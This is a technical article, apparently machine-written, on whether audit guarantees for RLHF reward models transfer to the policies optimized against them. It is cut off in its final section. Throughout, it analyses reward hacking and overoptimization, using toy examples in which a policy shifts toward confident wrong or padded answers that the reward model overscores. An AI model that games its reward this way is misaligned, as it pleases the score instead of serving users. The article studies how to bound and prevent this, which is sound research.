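# Do guarantees certified on a reward model hold for the policy trained against it?

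## What is certified about a reward model, and how training changes the data

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, an estimate of how good the response is. Developers of language models use reward models because nobody has a formula for a helpful or well-judged answer, but people can look at two answers and say which is better. Developers train the reward model on a large collection of these comparisons so that it can score answers nobody has compared. They then train the language model to produce answers with high scores. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

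Developers usually test a reward model before training a policy against it, by checking its scores on a fixed set of prompts and responses. A good result describes the reward model's behaviour on that set. Training then shifts the policy toward responses that the reward model scores highly. Whether the test result still holds for these new responses depends on what the test measured and how hard the developers optimized the policy.

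### From comparisons to a trained policy

Write x for a prompt and y for a response. The true reward R(x, y) is the quality score that people actually care about, and nobody observes it directly. What the developers do observe is choices: an annotator sees two responses and picks one. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952, connects the two:

P(annotator prefers y₁ to y₂) = σ(R(x, y₁) − R(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

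When two responses have equal reward, each wins 50% of the time. A difference of 1 makes the better response win 73% of the time, and a difference of 6 makes it win 99.8% of the time. Developers fit a learned reward r by choosing the parameters that make the recorded choices most probable, which means minimizing the average of −log σ(r(x, winner) − r(x, loser)) over the collected pairs. The pairs usually come from the reference policy, π_ref, which is the language model before optimization ("policy" is the reinforcement-learning word for a model seen as a rule for choosing responses). The formula uses only differences in reward, so comparisons can identify only relative rewards, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) points out. Adding a constant to every score for one prompt does not change this average, so measuring a reward model's "error" requires fixing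 a zero point first.

Next comes the training of the policy π, which aims to maximize

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The KL divergence is the average, over responses from π, of log(π / π_ref). It measures in nats how far the policy has moved from its starting point, and β sets the price of moving. A smaller β means stronger optimization. This problem has an exact solution, the exponential tilt:

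π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Actual training runs only approximate the tilt, but most of the theory works with it because it is so explicit about the role of the learned reward. The score sits in an exponent. Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues (2026), in *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization*, conclude that reward modelling is more than a prediction problem, since a small average error under the reference policy does not by itself control the value of the policy that comes out.

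Developers can also use a reward model without training anything. In best-of-N sampling, they draw N responses from the reference policy and keep the one with the highest learned reward. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives the exact distribution of the response they keep, for a finite set of answers without tied scores. The probability of keeping a given answer is F^N − G^N, where F is the probability that a single draw scores no higher than that answer and G is the probability that it scores strictly lower. The paper also shows that log N − (N − 1)/N, which many papers had used as the KL divergence of best-of-N, is an upper bound, and that the actual divergence can be far smaller.

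Best-of-N depends only on the order of the scores. The tilt also depends on their size, because multiplying every score by a number has the same effect as dividing β by that number. Two reward models can therefore rank every pair of responses the same way and still lead to different policies, as *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) notes.

### Three answers to one prompt

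A toy case makes it possible to compute everything. Suppose there is one prompt and the reference policy has three possible answers to it.

| Answer | Probability under the reference policy | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.899 | 0 | 0 |
| Good | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| Exploit | 0.001 | −1 | 6 |

The exploit might be a confident, well-formatted reply that is wrong. By the Bradley–Terry formula, people would prefer it to the ordinary answer in 27% of comparisons, while the reward model predicts 99.8%. The fitting procedure can leave this large error in place because only about 20 of 10,000 pairs drawn from the reference policy compare the exploit with another answer. The error therefore raises the average training loss only from 0.673, the lowest possible value, to 0.681.

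### What an audit can certify

Auditors check some property of the reward model on an audit distribution, meaning the prompts and responses they use. In the toy case, this distribution is the reference policy itself. Researchers certify several quite different properties.

In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) measure a reward model's average error as the mean squared error under the reference policy, E[(r(x, y) − R(x, y))²]. They describe this as arguably the most common way to measure the mismatch between the reward model and the true reward. In the toy case it is 0.049. The mean absolute error, which is easier to interpret, is 0.007 on a scale where a good answer beats an ordinary one by 1.

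**Worst-case error** is the largest value of |r(x, y) − R(x, y)| over all responses. Here it is 7, while the average error is 0.007. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) connects average and worst-case error through the measure (1/t) · log E[exp(t · (r − R)²)], where the expectation is under the reference policy. As t goes to zero, this becomes the mean squared error, and as t grows without limit, it becomes the square of the worst-case error. For the three answers, it rises from 0.049 in the limit of small t to 1.25 at t = 0.1 and 42.1 at t = 1, and it approaches 49 as t grows further. The measured error of this reward model therefore depends almost entirely on how much weight t gives to an answer that the reference policy produces once in a thousand draws.

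**Ranking accuracy** is the probability that r puts two responses in the same order as R does. In the toy case, it is 98.9% for pairs of unlike answers. Public benchmarks also test how reward models rank responses. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) has 1,865 prompts, most with one right response and three wrong ones, and measures how often a reward model gives the right response the top score. Guessing would get 25%. The best model tested averaged 84.1 across six domains, but scored only 66.3 where the response had to follow a precise instruction. The responses came from a pool of 20 language models and some human writers, so the audit distribution behind these scores is not the developer's own reference policy.

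A reward model can be certified to have **no reliance on a feature** such as length. Lamparth and colleagues regress the learned reward on a set of features over the audit data and measure reliance on length by its coefficient. The certificate is that this coefficient equals zero. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) uses a more direct test on school mathematics problems. A reward model should prefer a correct answer to an incorrect one equally often whether the correct answer is concise (171 words on average) or padded (477 words). All five reward models tested failed. An older one favoured the padding. Several newer ones, whose makers had curated the data to remove that preference, had acquired the opposite bias and sometimes chose a short wrong answer over a long right one.

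For a reward model that returns an interval I(x, y) along with its score, **calibrated coverage** means that the interval contains the true reward with probability at least 1 − α, say 90%. (Theorists also use "coverage" to mean how much probability the audit distribution gives to the responses that the optimized policy produces.) Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, obtain such intervals by conformal prediction, widening them until enough of a held-out calibration set falls inside. Their proof needs the new response to be exchangeable with the calibration data, which means that shuffling them together would make no statistical difference. An answer that a policy gives because the reward model scores it highly is not exchangeable with that data, so the 90% guarantee no longer applies. The widths may still be a useful warning signal. Pan and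 colleagues report less reward hacking (training that raises the learned score without improving the answers) when they use the widths to down-weight doubtful scores.

A stronger version, conditional coverage, requires 1 − α coverage at every response. Pan and colleagues prove a weaker result. As the calibration set grows, the guarantee comes to hold for all but a vanishing share of responses, where the share is measured under the calibration distribution. The exploit makes up a very small share of that distribution, so the guarantee may not hold for it.

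**Robustness to small changes in the parameters** is the odd one out. In a common family of training algorithms, the policy draws several answers to a prompt, and the update makes an answer more likely if it scores above the group's average and less likely if it scores below. The difference from the average is the answer's advantage, A. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, ask how far one would have to move the reward model's parameters to flip the sign of A. If only the final linear layer may move, the answer is

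Δ = |A| / ‖h − h̄‖

where h is the reward model's internal representation of the answer and h̄ the group's mean representation. Ono and colleagues compute Δ afresh on the policy's current answers, so it does not go stale. It certifies stability, though, and a stable score can be wrong. Take a group of three ordinary answers and one exploit. The exploit's learned advantage is +4.5 and its true advantage is −0.75. The bigger the overestimate, the bigger the numerator of Δ. Ono and colleagues' bet is that wrong signs tend to be fragile ones, and in their experiments, where they gave fragile answers less weight, the policy had a better win rate than the baselines in most settings. That makes Δ a good heuristic for finding suspect scores, and leaves open the case of a reward model that is wrong by a wide margin.

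Average error, ranking accuracy, reliance on a feature and ordinary calibrated coverage are all averages over a distribution, so they can change when the distribution changes, even if the reward model stays the same. Lamparth and colleagues make this point about reliance on length, which they treat as a joint statistic of the reward model, the features and the audit distribution. Δ is defined for one answer in one group. Only worst-case error covers all responses, and a bound on it holds under any policy. If the error is nowhere larger than 0.1, its average is at most 0.1 for every policy. Such a bound is hard to get. An auditor who samples 1,000 responses in the toy case has a 37% chance of never seeing the exploit, and that case has only three possible answers, vastly fewer than a real language model has.

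### The distribution that the certified model selects

Let Q(r, μ) be a property of the reward model r that averages over a distribution μ, such as "the mean absolute error of r under μ is at most 0.01". An audit establishes Q(r, μ_audit), but the developers need Q(r, μ_π), where μ_π is the policy-induced distribution, meaning the prompts and responses that arise when the optimized policy π answers. Because π was trained to maximize r, μ_π depends on the same reward model that is being tested.

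*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, calls this discrepancy the "reward-model generalization gap", meaning the difference between how well the model predicts preferences on its training distribution and how well it predicts them on the optimized policy's distribution. For the three answers, the exponential tilt fully describes how training changes the distribution. The last column uses an interval of 0.5 on either side of the learned score.

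| | Exploit's share | Mean learned reward | Mean true reward | Mean absolute error | Unlike pairs ranked correctly | Intervals containing the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.1% | 0.106 | 0.099 | 0.007 | 98.9% | 99.9% |
| β = 2 | 1.9% | 0.263 | 0.134 | 0.130 | 87.4% | 98.1% |
| β = 1 | 25.6% | 1.710 | −0.084 | 1.79 | 34.1% | 74.4% |
| β = 0.5 | 99.0% | 5.945 | −0.986 | 6.93 | 0.2% | 1.0% |

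Mild optimization (β = 2) improves on the starting policy, although the mean error has already grown about eighteenfold. At β = 1, the error is 256 times the audited figure, and the policy is worse than the starting one. The learned reward rises all the way down the table. Overoptimization is the stretch where it keeps rising while the true reward falls, and researchers have measured the same pattern in real language models. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, distinguishes this from overfitting, where a model does well on its training data but badly on fresh data of the type it is meant for. In the toy case, the reward model would most likely have passed another audit on a fresh sample from the reference policy.

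Best-of-N also fails, but only at much larger N. By Beirami and colleagues' formula, its mean true reward climbs to 0.908 at N = 38, where the exploit is still selected less than 4% of the time, and drops below zero only from N = 693. Over the same three answers, no value of β raises the tilt's mean true reward much above 0.134. The tilt does worse because it depends on the size of the exploit's learned reward, which is 6, while best-of-N depends only on the exploit ranking first. Lowering that learned reward to 1.1 would leave best-of-N unchanged but raise the tilt's mean true reward at β = 1 from −0.084 to 0.229. Ranking accuracy on the audit would be 98.9% either way, so a benchmark that counts correct rankings would score the two reward models the same.

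Training reaches the tilt in small steps, and Pan and colleagues give a worked example of one. A user asks for a brief, practical tip, and the policy draws four replies. One is concise and useful and scores 8.0. Another ignores the word "brief", adds a lot of bold type and buzzwords, and scores 20.0. That score raises the group's average to 9.0, which leaves the useful reply below average. After rescaling, the useful reply's advantage is −0.15 and the padded one's is +1.66, so the update makes the useful reply less likely and the padded one more likely.

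Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of a model's inputs while the right answer for each input stays the same, as when doctors at one hospital use a diagnostic model developed at another. RLHF fits this definition because training changes the distribution of responses but not the true reward of each response, and *From Approximation to Emergence* calls reward hacking "the alignment analogue of covariate shift". Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, take the same view and work out a consequence. If the class of reward models is misspecified, meaning that it does not contain the true reward, the model that best fits the reference policy's responses generally differs from the one that best fits the current policy's responses, and no amount of data from the reference policy will close the gap.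 If the class did contain the true reward, unlimited data would make the learned reward correct on every response the reference policy can give, and there would be nothing to exploit.

Their argument applies to any movement of the policy, in whatever direction. In ordinary covariate shift the direction has nothing to do with the model's mistakes. The second hospital did not choose its patients for being the ones the model gets wrong. If some unrelated change made the exploit twice as common, the mean error in the toy case would go from 0.007 to 0.014. Under the tilt, direction is the whole problem. Write the learned reward as R + e, where e is the error. The factor by which training multiplies an answer's probability is then

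exp(R / β) · exp(e / β) / Z

The first term makes an answer more common when its true reward is high, and the second when the reward model overestimates it. At β = 1, an overestimate of 7 makes an answer about 1,100 times more common, relative to the others, than a correct score would have. Liu and colleagues describe this as optimization concentrating where the error is large and positive, although they define error as true minus learned reward, so its sign must be flipped to match that description. An underestimate makes an answer less common than a correct score would. If the reward model had scored the exploit at −8 instead of 6, it would still have been wrong by 7 points on one answer in a thousand, and the audit would have shown the same mean error of 0.007. Training would then have almost eliminated the exploit, and the mean true reward would have risen to 0.232 at β = 1 and to 0.451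 at β = 0.5.

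## Bounds that carry an error guarantee over to the optimized policy

One identity connects a reward model's error under the reference policy, which an auditor can measure, with its error under the optimized policy π, which the developers need. Write w = π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) for the factor by which training has multiplied a response's probability, and e = r − R for the error, as before. Then

E_π|e| = E_ref[w · |e|]

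where the subscript names the policy that produces the responses. The right-hand side is an average over the distribution that the auditor tested. But it is the average of a product, and the audit measures only one of the two factors. Statisticians call this step a change of measure. The known transfer bounds all start from it and differ in how they separate w from e.

### From worst-case error to KL divergence

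A bound M on the worst-case error also holds for the optimized policy. Replacing |e| by M gives E_π|e| ≤ M, because w averages to 1 under the reference policy.

Usually the auditor has only an average. With the mean absolute error, one can replace w by its largest value, C∞:

E_π|e| ≤ C∞ · E_ref|e|

Huang and colleagues call C∞ the uniform coverage coefficient, and a large value means poor coverage. Best-of-N limits C∞ because it can't make any response more than N times as likely as before. The average error therefore grows at most N-fold, however bad the reward model is. The exponential tilt has no such built-in limit. If scores range over an interval of length B, the tilt can multiply a response's probability by almost exp(B/β).

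With the mean squared error (MSE), the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives a bound that depends on a typical ratio instead of the largest one:

E_π|e| ≤ √(C · MSE), where C = E_ref[w²] = E_π[w]

C is the average ratio over the optimized policy's responses. It equals 1 plus the chi-squared divergence between the two policies (some papers define the divergence with an extra factor of ½). C is never larger than C∞ and can be far smaller. For example, if training raises the probability of one answer from one in a million to one in a thousand and barely changes the rest, C∞ is 1,000 and C is about 2.

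The KL divergence is smaller still, 0.006 nats in that example, and it is the quantity that developers normally track. To use it, they need to know more about the tails of the error. The tool is the entropy inequality, which holds for any function f:

E_π[f] ≤ KL(π ‖ π_ref) + log E_ref[exp(f)]

To prove the bound, let q be the reference policy reweighted by exp(f) and renormalized. Then KL(π ‖ q) = KL(π ‖ π_ref) − E_π[f] + log E_ref[exp(f)]. The bound follows because a KL divergence cannot be negative.

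Now suppose the error is sub-Gaussian under the reference policy, meaning that its tails are no heavier than those of a bell curve. Precisely, if m is its mean, there is a number σ (unrelated to the logistic function) such that E_ref[exp(t(e − m))] ≤ exp(σ²t²/2) for every t. Putting f = t(e − m) into the inequality and dividing by t gives

E_π[e] − m ≤ KL/t + σ²t/2

The best choice of t is √(2·KL)/σ, which leaves

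E_π[e] ≤ m + σ√(2·KL)

*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) applies the same steps to the true reward. If true rewards are Gaussian with standard deviation σ and the reference policy picks responses without regard to reward, optimization within a given KL budget can raise true reward by at most σ√(2·KL). The paper combines this bound with a limit set by the amount of preference data. The upper bounds on the gain in true reward and on the growth in error both rise with the square root of the KL divergence, so a KL budget alone does not determine whether the gain will exceed the growth in error.

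The entropy inequality also explains Aminian and colleagues' error measure, which moves from average toward worst-case error as t grows. Setting f = t·e² shows that the mean squared error under π is at most KL/t plus that measure.

### The bounds on the three-answer example

All four bounds are easy to compute for the ordinary answer, the good answer and the exploit. The reward model's only error is on the exploit, whose reward it overestimates by 7.

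| | β = 2 | β = 1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest ratio, C∞ | 18.5 | 256 | 990 |
| Mean ratio, C | 1.34 | 66.3 | 980 |
| KL divergence (nats) | 0.05 | 1.26 | 6.79 |
| **Actual mean absolute error** | **0.130** | **1.79** | **6.93** |
| Bound from worst-case error | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Bound from mean absolute error and C∞ | 0.130 | 1.79 | 6.93 |
| Bound from mean squared error and C | 0.256 | 1.80 | 6.93 |
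| Bound from sub-Gaussian tails and KL | 0.61 | 2.99 | 6.94 |

The bound from C∞ is exact here because the only answer with an error is also the one whose probability grew most. At β = 1, the chi-squared bound is √(66.3 × 0.049) = 1.80, and the actual error is 1.79.

The near-equality in the example can arise for any policy. Cauchy–Schwarz becomes an equality when |e| is proportional to w, meaning that the reward model is most wrong where training added the most probability. Such an error can always be constructed, so no bound that uses only C and the mean squared error can be tighter. Exploitation pushes errors toward this worst case because overestimates tend to make w larger.

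The σ in the KL row is hard to estimate. The smallest σ that satisfies the definition for this error is 1.88, although the error's standard deviation is only 0.22. Using the standard deviation instead would give a "bound" of 0.36 at β = 1, about a fifth of the actual error. An auditor whose sample misses the exploit would estimate σ as zero.

The chi-squared argument also covers properties other than error. If an interval misses the true reward with probability α under the reference policy, it misses with probability at most √(C · α) under π. In the example, α is 0.001, so the bound at β = 1 is 25.8%, and the actual rate is 25.6%. The bound is much weaker for ranking accuracy, because ranking involves pairs of responses. When both responses come from the new policy, C is squared inside the root, so the probability of a wrong order is at most C times the square root of its value under the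 reference policy. Here that bound is 66.3 × √0.002, or about 3, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1.

Developers care more about true reward than about error, and a bound on error implies that the true reward of π is at least its learned reward minus √(C · MSE). At β = 2, this guarantees a true reward of at least 0.007. True reward rose from 0.099 for the starting policy to 0.134 for the optimized one, but the bound is too low to certify this improvement.

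### A bound for a whole RLHF run

Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, put the chi-squared bound to work on the full procedure. Suppose the developers evaluate a policy on n prompts with K responses each, averaging the learned reward minus the KL penalty. How far can this number be from the same objective computed with the true reward and unlimited samples? With rewards between 0 and 1, the gap is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no larger than the sum of three terms:

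- sampling error: (1 + 2βτ) · (√(log(4/δ) / 2n) + √(log(4/δ) / 2nK))
- reward-shift error: √(C · MSE)
- clipping error: β · E_π|ℓ − ℓ_τ|

Here ℓ is log w, which the KL penalty averages, and ℓ_τ is ℓ clipped to [−τ, τ]. Practitioners clip it to keep rare extreme values from destabilizing training.

The bound needs only mild assumptions. The optimized policy must not produce anything that has zero probability under the reward model's training distribution, and C, the mean squared error, and the average size of ℓ must all be finite. The bound also treats the policy as fixed before the evaluation, but a second theorem removes that restriction by enlarging the sampling term.

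More evaluation shrinks only the sampling term. With 10,000 prompts, one response each, β = 0.1, τ = 5 and 95% confidence, the sampling term is 0.06. If the reward model's root-mean-squared error is 0.05 and C is 66.3, as in the three-answer example at β = 1, the reward-shift term is 0.41 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Tang and colleagues also use separate coefficients for changes in the prompts and changes in the responses, and their bound multiplies the two. Suppose coding questions make up 5% of the labelled prompts and 50% of the prompts in use. The prompt coefficient is then 0.5²/0.05 + 0.5²/0.95 = 5.3, and a response coefficient of 66.3 becomes a joint coefficient of about 350.

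The mean squared error is also hard to audit in practice. It compares the learned reward with the true one, which, as Tang and colleagues note, pairwise preference labels do not usually reveal. The difficulty is greatest at high scores, where the optimized policy ends up, because raising a reward difference from 6 to 7 only moves the better response's win rate from 99.8% to 99.9%, and annotators would need thousands of comparisons to detect the change.

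### Why a KL limit fails when errors have heavy tails

The KL bound requires sub-Gaussian tails. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that the bound fails completely without some such condition. The paper calls a distribution heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential exp(−tx) with t > 0. If the learned reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, a policy can have an arbitrarily high mean learned reward while its KL divergence from the reference policy is arbitrarily close to zero.

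The construction scales up the probabilities of all responses that score above a high threshold T until those probabilities add up to c/T. These responses contribute at least c to the mean, since each scores more than T. The KL divergence is roughly (c/T) · log(1 / P(score > T)). With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than T, so the KL divergence goes to zero as T increases.

For instance, suppose the score exceeds x with probability 1/x³ and c is 10. With T = 1,000, the new policy gives an extreme response once in 100 answers, the mean score rises by 15, and the KL divergence is 0.15 nats. With T = 1,000,000, it gives one once in 100,000 answers, and the mean still rises by 15, but the KL divergence is only 0.0003 nats. If the true reward has light tails, a policy this close to the reference policy must have almost the same true reward, so nearly all of the gain is error, and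 no function of the KL divergence can bound it.

In the same example, the chi-squared coefficient C moves in the opposite direction, rising from about 100,000 at the lower threshold to 100 million at the higher one. This is because it weights each response by the ratio w, while the KL divergence weights it by log w. The chi-squared bound therefore still holds for this distribution. It requires a finite mean squared error, while the KL bound requires exponentially small tails.

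A real reward model's scores cannot strictly be heavy-tailed, because a language model with a limited response length has finitely many responses, but they could still behave that way over the range that matters. Kwa and colleagues looked at two open reward models. When they scored 16,000 responses from Llama 7B-chat with one of them, Starling 7B-alpha, the scores looked approximately normal. Random token sequences gave a more ambiguous picture. They also searched for token sequences that Starling scores very highly. A policy that used the best one in 1% of its answers would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the reference policy and gain less than 0.03 in learned reward, which is very little for so large a divergence. However, the search covered a tiny part of the space, and light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors but do not prove them.

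Light tails alone do not guarantee a good outcome. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the true reward is unbounded, and it and the error are independent and light-tailed, then the true reward grows without limit as β goes to zero. This result depends mainly on independence. They give a case without it, in which the error has light tails and averages zero at every level of true reward, but is large only for mediocre responses. Selecting for ever higher scores then picks out mediocre responses, because only those have big overestimates. They suspect that dependence of this kind, more than heavy tails, explains the overoptimization that researchers have measured. The exploit fits that explanation, since its error is bounded, and therefore light-tailed, and occurs on the answer with the lowest true reward.

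### Penalizing the coverage coefficient

If √(C · MSE) limits the damage, developers can penalize C during training instead of the KL divergence. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, start from the correlation ρ between the learned and the true reward under the reference policy. Writing s_r and s_R for the standard deviations of the two rewards there, they prove that

(gain in true reward) / s_R ≥ (1/ρ) · [(gain in learned reward) / s_r − √((1 − ρ²) · (C − 1))]

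This follows from splitting the standardized learned reward into ρ times the standardized true reward and a remainder that is uncorrelated with the true reward. Cauchy–Schwarz limits how much training can raise the average of the remainder, so the rest of any gain in the learned reward must come from an increase in the true reward.

This inequality works better than subtracting √(C · MSE), because it compares the new policy with the old one and subtracts a penalty only for the part of the learned reward that is unrelated to the true one. In the three-answer example, ρ is 0.78. At β = 2 the inequality guarantees a gain of at least 0.032, and the actual gain is 0.035. At β = 1 it allows a loss of up to 0.188, and the actual loss is 0.183. But an auditor needs the true reward to calculate ρ, and would get exactly 1 from a sample that doesn't include the exploit.

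Laidlaw and colleagues turn the right-hand side of the bound into a training objective, the learned reward minus λ√(C − 1), where λ = s_r√(1 − ρ²). A more accurate reward model therefore needs a smaller penalty. If training pushes the bound above zero, the true reward has gone up, but training is not guaranteed to achieve this.

Experiments tested this in five environments. In the RLHF environment, a larger reward model served as the true reward, and the starting policy scored 16.37. Training without a penalty lowered the score to 9.16, while the best KL penalty raised it to 16.81 and the best chi-squared penalty to 16.94. Both penalties did far better than none, but the KL score varied by 0.27 between random seeds, so the evidence that chi-squared is better for RLHF is weak.

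In tasks with many steps, a policy's actions change the situations it later meets, so small changes in those actions can add up to a very different distribution of situations. In a simulation of insulin dosing, policies trained with penalties on the distribution of actions scored about −73 to −75 thousand, no better than the starting policy's −72.6 thousand. A chi-squared penalty on the joint distribution of situations and actions raised the score to −47.6 thousand, close to the −43.4 thousand of a policy trained on the true reward. The two kinds of penalty are equivalent for a chatbot that gives a single reply, but for agents that use tools or hold long conversations, the coefficient in the bound has to cover situations as well as actions.

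Huang and colleagues study a related penalty, (λ/2) · C, and here the algebra has a pleasant surprise. Let π be the policy that maximizes the learned reward minus this penalty, and let π* be any other policy, with coefficient C*. Three steps compare their true rewards:

1. The learned reward of π* is at least its true reward minus √(C* · MSE).
2. By the choice of π, its learned reward minus (λ/2)C is at least that of π* minus (λ/2)C*.
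3. The true reward of π is at least its learned reward minus √(C · MSE), and √(C · MSE) is never more than (λ/2)C + MSE/(2λ).

Adding these up, the term (λ/2)C cancels. The optimized policy falls short of π* by at most

√(C* · MSE) + (λ/2)C* + MSE/(2λ)

The bound now depends on C*, the coefficient of the policy one would like to match, and no longer on the coefficient of the optimized policy, which could have taken any value. With λ = √(MSE/C*), the shortfall is at most 2√(C* · MSE). A KL penalty would not work in step 3, because the KL divergence does not limit C.

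Theorists call this approach pessimism because it treats responses that the data hardly cover as if the reward model had overestimated them. Huang and colleagues also prove that no method can do much better. Any method that chooses responses using the reference policy and the reward model will, in some case, fall short of a policy with coefficient at most C* by at least ¼√(C* · MSE). Best-of-N does worse in general. Its error term grows like √(N · MSE), so N has to be large enough for the samples to include good responses but small enough to keep out exploits. Even with the best N, the shortfall can be proportional to the cube root of the mean squared error, whereas pessimism keeps it proportional to the square root.

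The chi-squared penalty leads to a different formula from the exponential tilt:

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · max(0, (r(x, y) − c) / λ)

where c is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. A response's probability now grows in a straight line with its score. On the three answers this makes a dramatic difference. With λ = 0.106, the chi-squared policy gives the good answer 94.3% of the time and the exploit 5.7%, for a true reward of 0.887, against about 0.13 for the tilt at its best. The bound on its error is 0.77 and its learned reward is 1.28, so the developers could have guaranteed at least 0.51 in advance, if they knew the mean squared error. The penalty still needs a sensible λ. Below about 0.011 the exploit takes over again and the policy is worse than the one it started from.

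Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, had earlier used the same idea to train policies directly on preference data. They construct a case in which KL regularization of any strength either allows overoptimization or barely changes the policy, while the chi-squared version succeeds. However, the best λ depends on the coverage and value of policies that nobody has evaluated, and they have no method for choosing it from data. A cautious default still gives a guarantee, but one proportional to C* instead of the square root of C*.

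Experiments with real models show smaller gains than the toy case. Huang and colleagues implemented the chi-squared policy by drawing responses and accepting each with a probability that depends on its score. They compared it with best-of-8,192 on mathematics and knowledge questions. With the weakest of four reward models, best-of-N made a small language model 5.6% less accurate on school mathematics than with no selection, while the chi-squared policy left accuracy roughly unchanged (+0.9%). With a better reward model, best-of-N gained 12.1% and the chi-squared policy 12.0%. Many of the other differences were within the margin of error, and the comparison favours the chi-squared policy, because it used the best λ for each task while N stayed fixed. Huang and colleagues suspect that the tasks were too easy to expose the weakness of best-of-N. When an answer is either right or wrong, C and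 C∞ are equal for a policy that spreads its probability over the correct answers in proportion to the reference policy, and in theory best-of-N with a well-chosen N then does almost as well as the chi-squared policy.

### Fitting the reward model where the policy will go

Developers can also reduce the other of the two factors in the bounds by making the reward model accurate on the responses that the tilted policy will give. Higuchi and colleagues analyse this approach in a stylized setting. The inputs are Gaussian vectors, the true reward depends on a single hidden direction in them, and a small neural network has to find that direction and then fit the reward along it. Each training example is weighted in proportion to exp(score/β), so the fit concentrates where the tilted policy will.

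They compare two sources for the score in that weight. One is the observed label, a noisy reading of the true reward. The other is an earlier, frozen reward model, which is closer to what a real pipeline could do. For both, the loss in true reward due to imperfect learning is at most a constant times

(1/β) · D · (root-mean-squared error under the weighted distribution)

where D measures how well the weighted distribution covers everything between the ideal tilted policy and the learned one. Adding a constant to all scores does not count as error, since it does not change the tilt.

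Lowering β makes the learning problem harder, especially when the weights come from the frozen model. If we ignore D and assume the true reward has an ordinary rounded peak, halving β multiplies the bound on the network's approximation error by about 3.4 when the weights come from labels. With weights from a frozen model, the factor grows with the number of directions the network uses, and is 64 for ten directions. Higuchi and colleagues conclude that each reward model has a range of β for which the learning error stays tolerable, and that developers should stay within it even if they would prefer stronger optimization.

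Labels do not necessarily make better weights than the learned reward. In the three-answer example, weighting by the true reward at β = 1 would cut the exploit's share of the training data from 0.1% to 0.03%, because its true reward is low. Weighting by the flawed learned reward would raise that share to 25.6%, and annotators would almost certainly notice the exploit. The frozen model's mistakes mean the fit needs more data, but weighting by that model also shows where the mistakes are. In the theorem, the difference between the two weightings appears in D, which becomes large when the training data miss a region that the learned policy visits.

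### Coverage of long responses

All these bounds are weak if C is very large, as it may be for real responses. C is always at least exp(KL), so a policy with a KL divergence of 10 nats from its reference has a C of at least 22,000. To keep the chi-squared bound for that policy below 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, the reward model's root-mean-squared error would have to be below 0.0007.

Longer responses make this worse. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025), a paper on estimating the quality of language models from logged responses, includes a result for sequences of independent tokens. If the new policy differs from the old one by δ nats per token, the probability that the old policy produces something typical of the new one shrinks exponentially in δ times the length. The chi-squared coefficient also grows exponentially with length. Even a coefficient of 1.05 per token becomes about 300 million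 over 400 tokens.

Estimating C is also hard. Developers can compute w for any response from the probabilities both policies assign it, and C is the average of w over the new policy's responses. But rare, huge values dominate that average. Suppose log w is normally distributed with mean 20 and standard deviation 5. The responses that contribute most to C lie five standard deviations above the mean, and only about one response in 3.5 million is that extreme. An average over a few thousand responses would almost certainly be far too low, making the bound look much safer than it is.

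One option is to limit w by design, as best-of-N and the chi-squared penalty do, which removes the need to estimate C. But if no response can become more than, say, 1,000 times as likely as it was under the reference policy, the trained policy cannot learn to give answers that the reference policy would almost never have produced.

Another answer is to compute C over only the features that determine the reward model's error, rather than over whole strings of tokens. If the error depends only on some feature of the response, such as its length or formatting, the bound holds with the coefficient for that feature alone, which is never larger than the coefficient for whole strings and may be much smaller. The simulation in *Causal Judge Evaluation* unintentionally illustrates this. As sequences grew from 25 to 400 tokens, estimates that reweighted old responses became 20 to 50 times less accurate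 for medium and large changes of policy, while direct evaluation stayed equally accurate at every length. But the quality score depended only on the first token, so weights based on that token alone would not have deteriorated. To use this approach, an auditor has to know which features the error depends on, and an exploit may well depend on one that nobody listed.

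## What tests on fixed data cannot certify: a theorem and its experiments

Developers who know a reward model favours some feature of responses, such as length, often correct the scores for it and then test the corrected model on fixed data. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no such test can establish that the correction will improve the trained policy, even if the testers know the true reward of every response in their data. After the correction, the policy may change on other features the reward model favours, and its answers may get worse. They call this reward bias substitution.

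### Correcting the scores for one feature

A feature is a number that one can compute from a prompt and a response, such as the word count or a rating of how confident the answer sounds. Take a list of features φ₁, …, φ_K and write Φ for the column that contains them. The linear reliance of the learned reward r on these features is the list of coefficients that best approximates r by a weighted sum of them on the audit distribution:

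g = E[ΦΦᵀ]⁻¹ · E[Φ · r]

A single-feature correction is any change to r that brings one chosen coefficient closer to zero. The standard version subtracts the feature's whole contribution:

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) − g₁ · φ₁(x, y)

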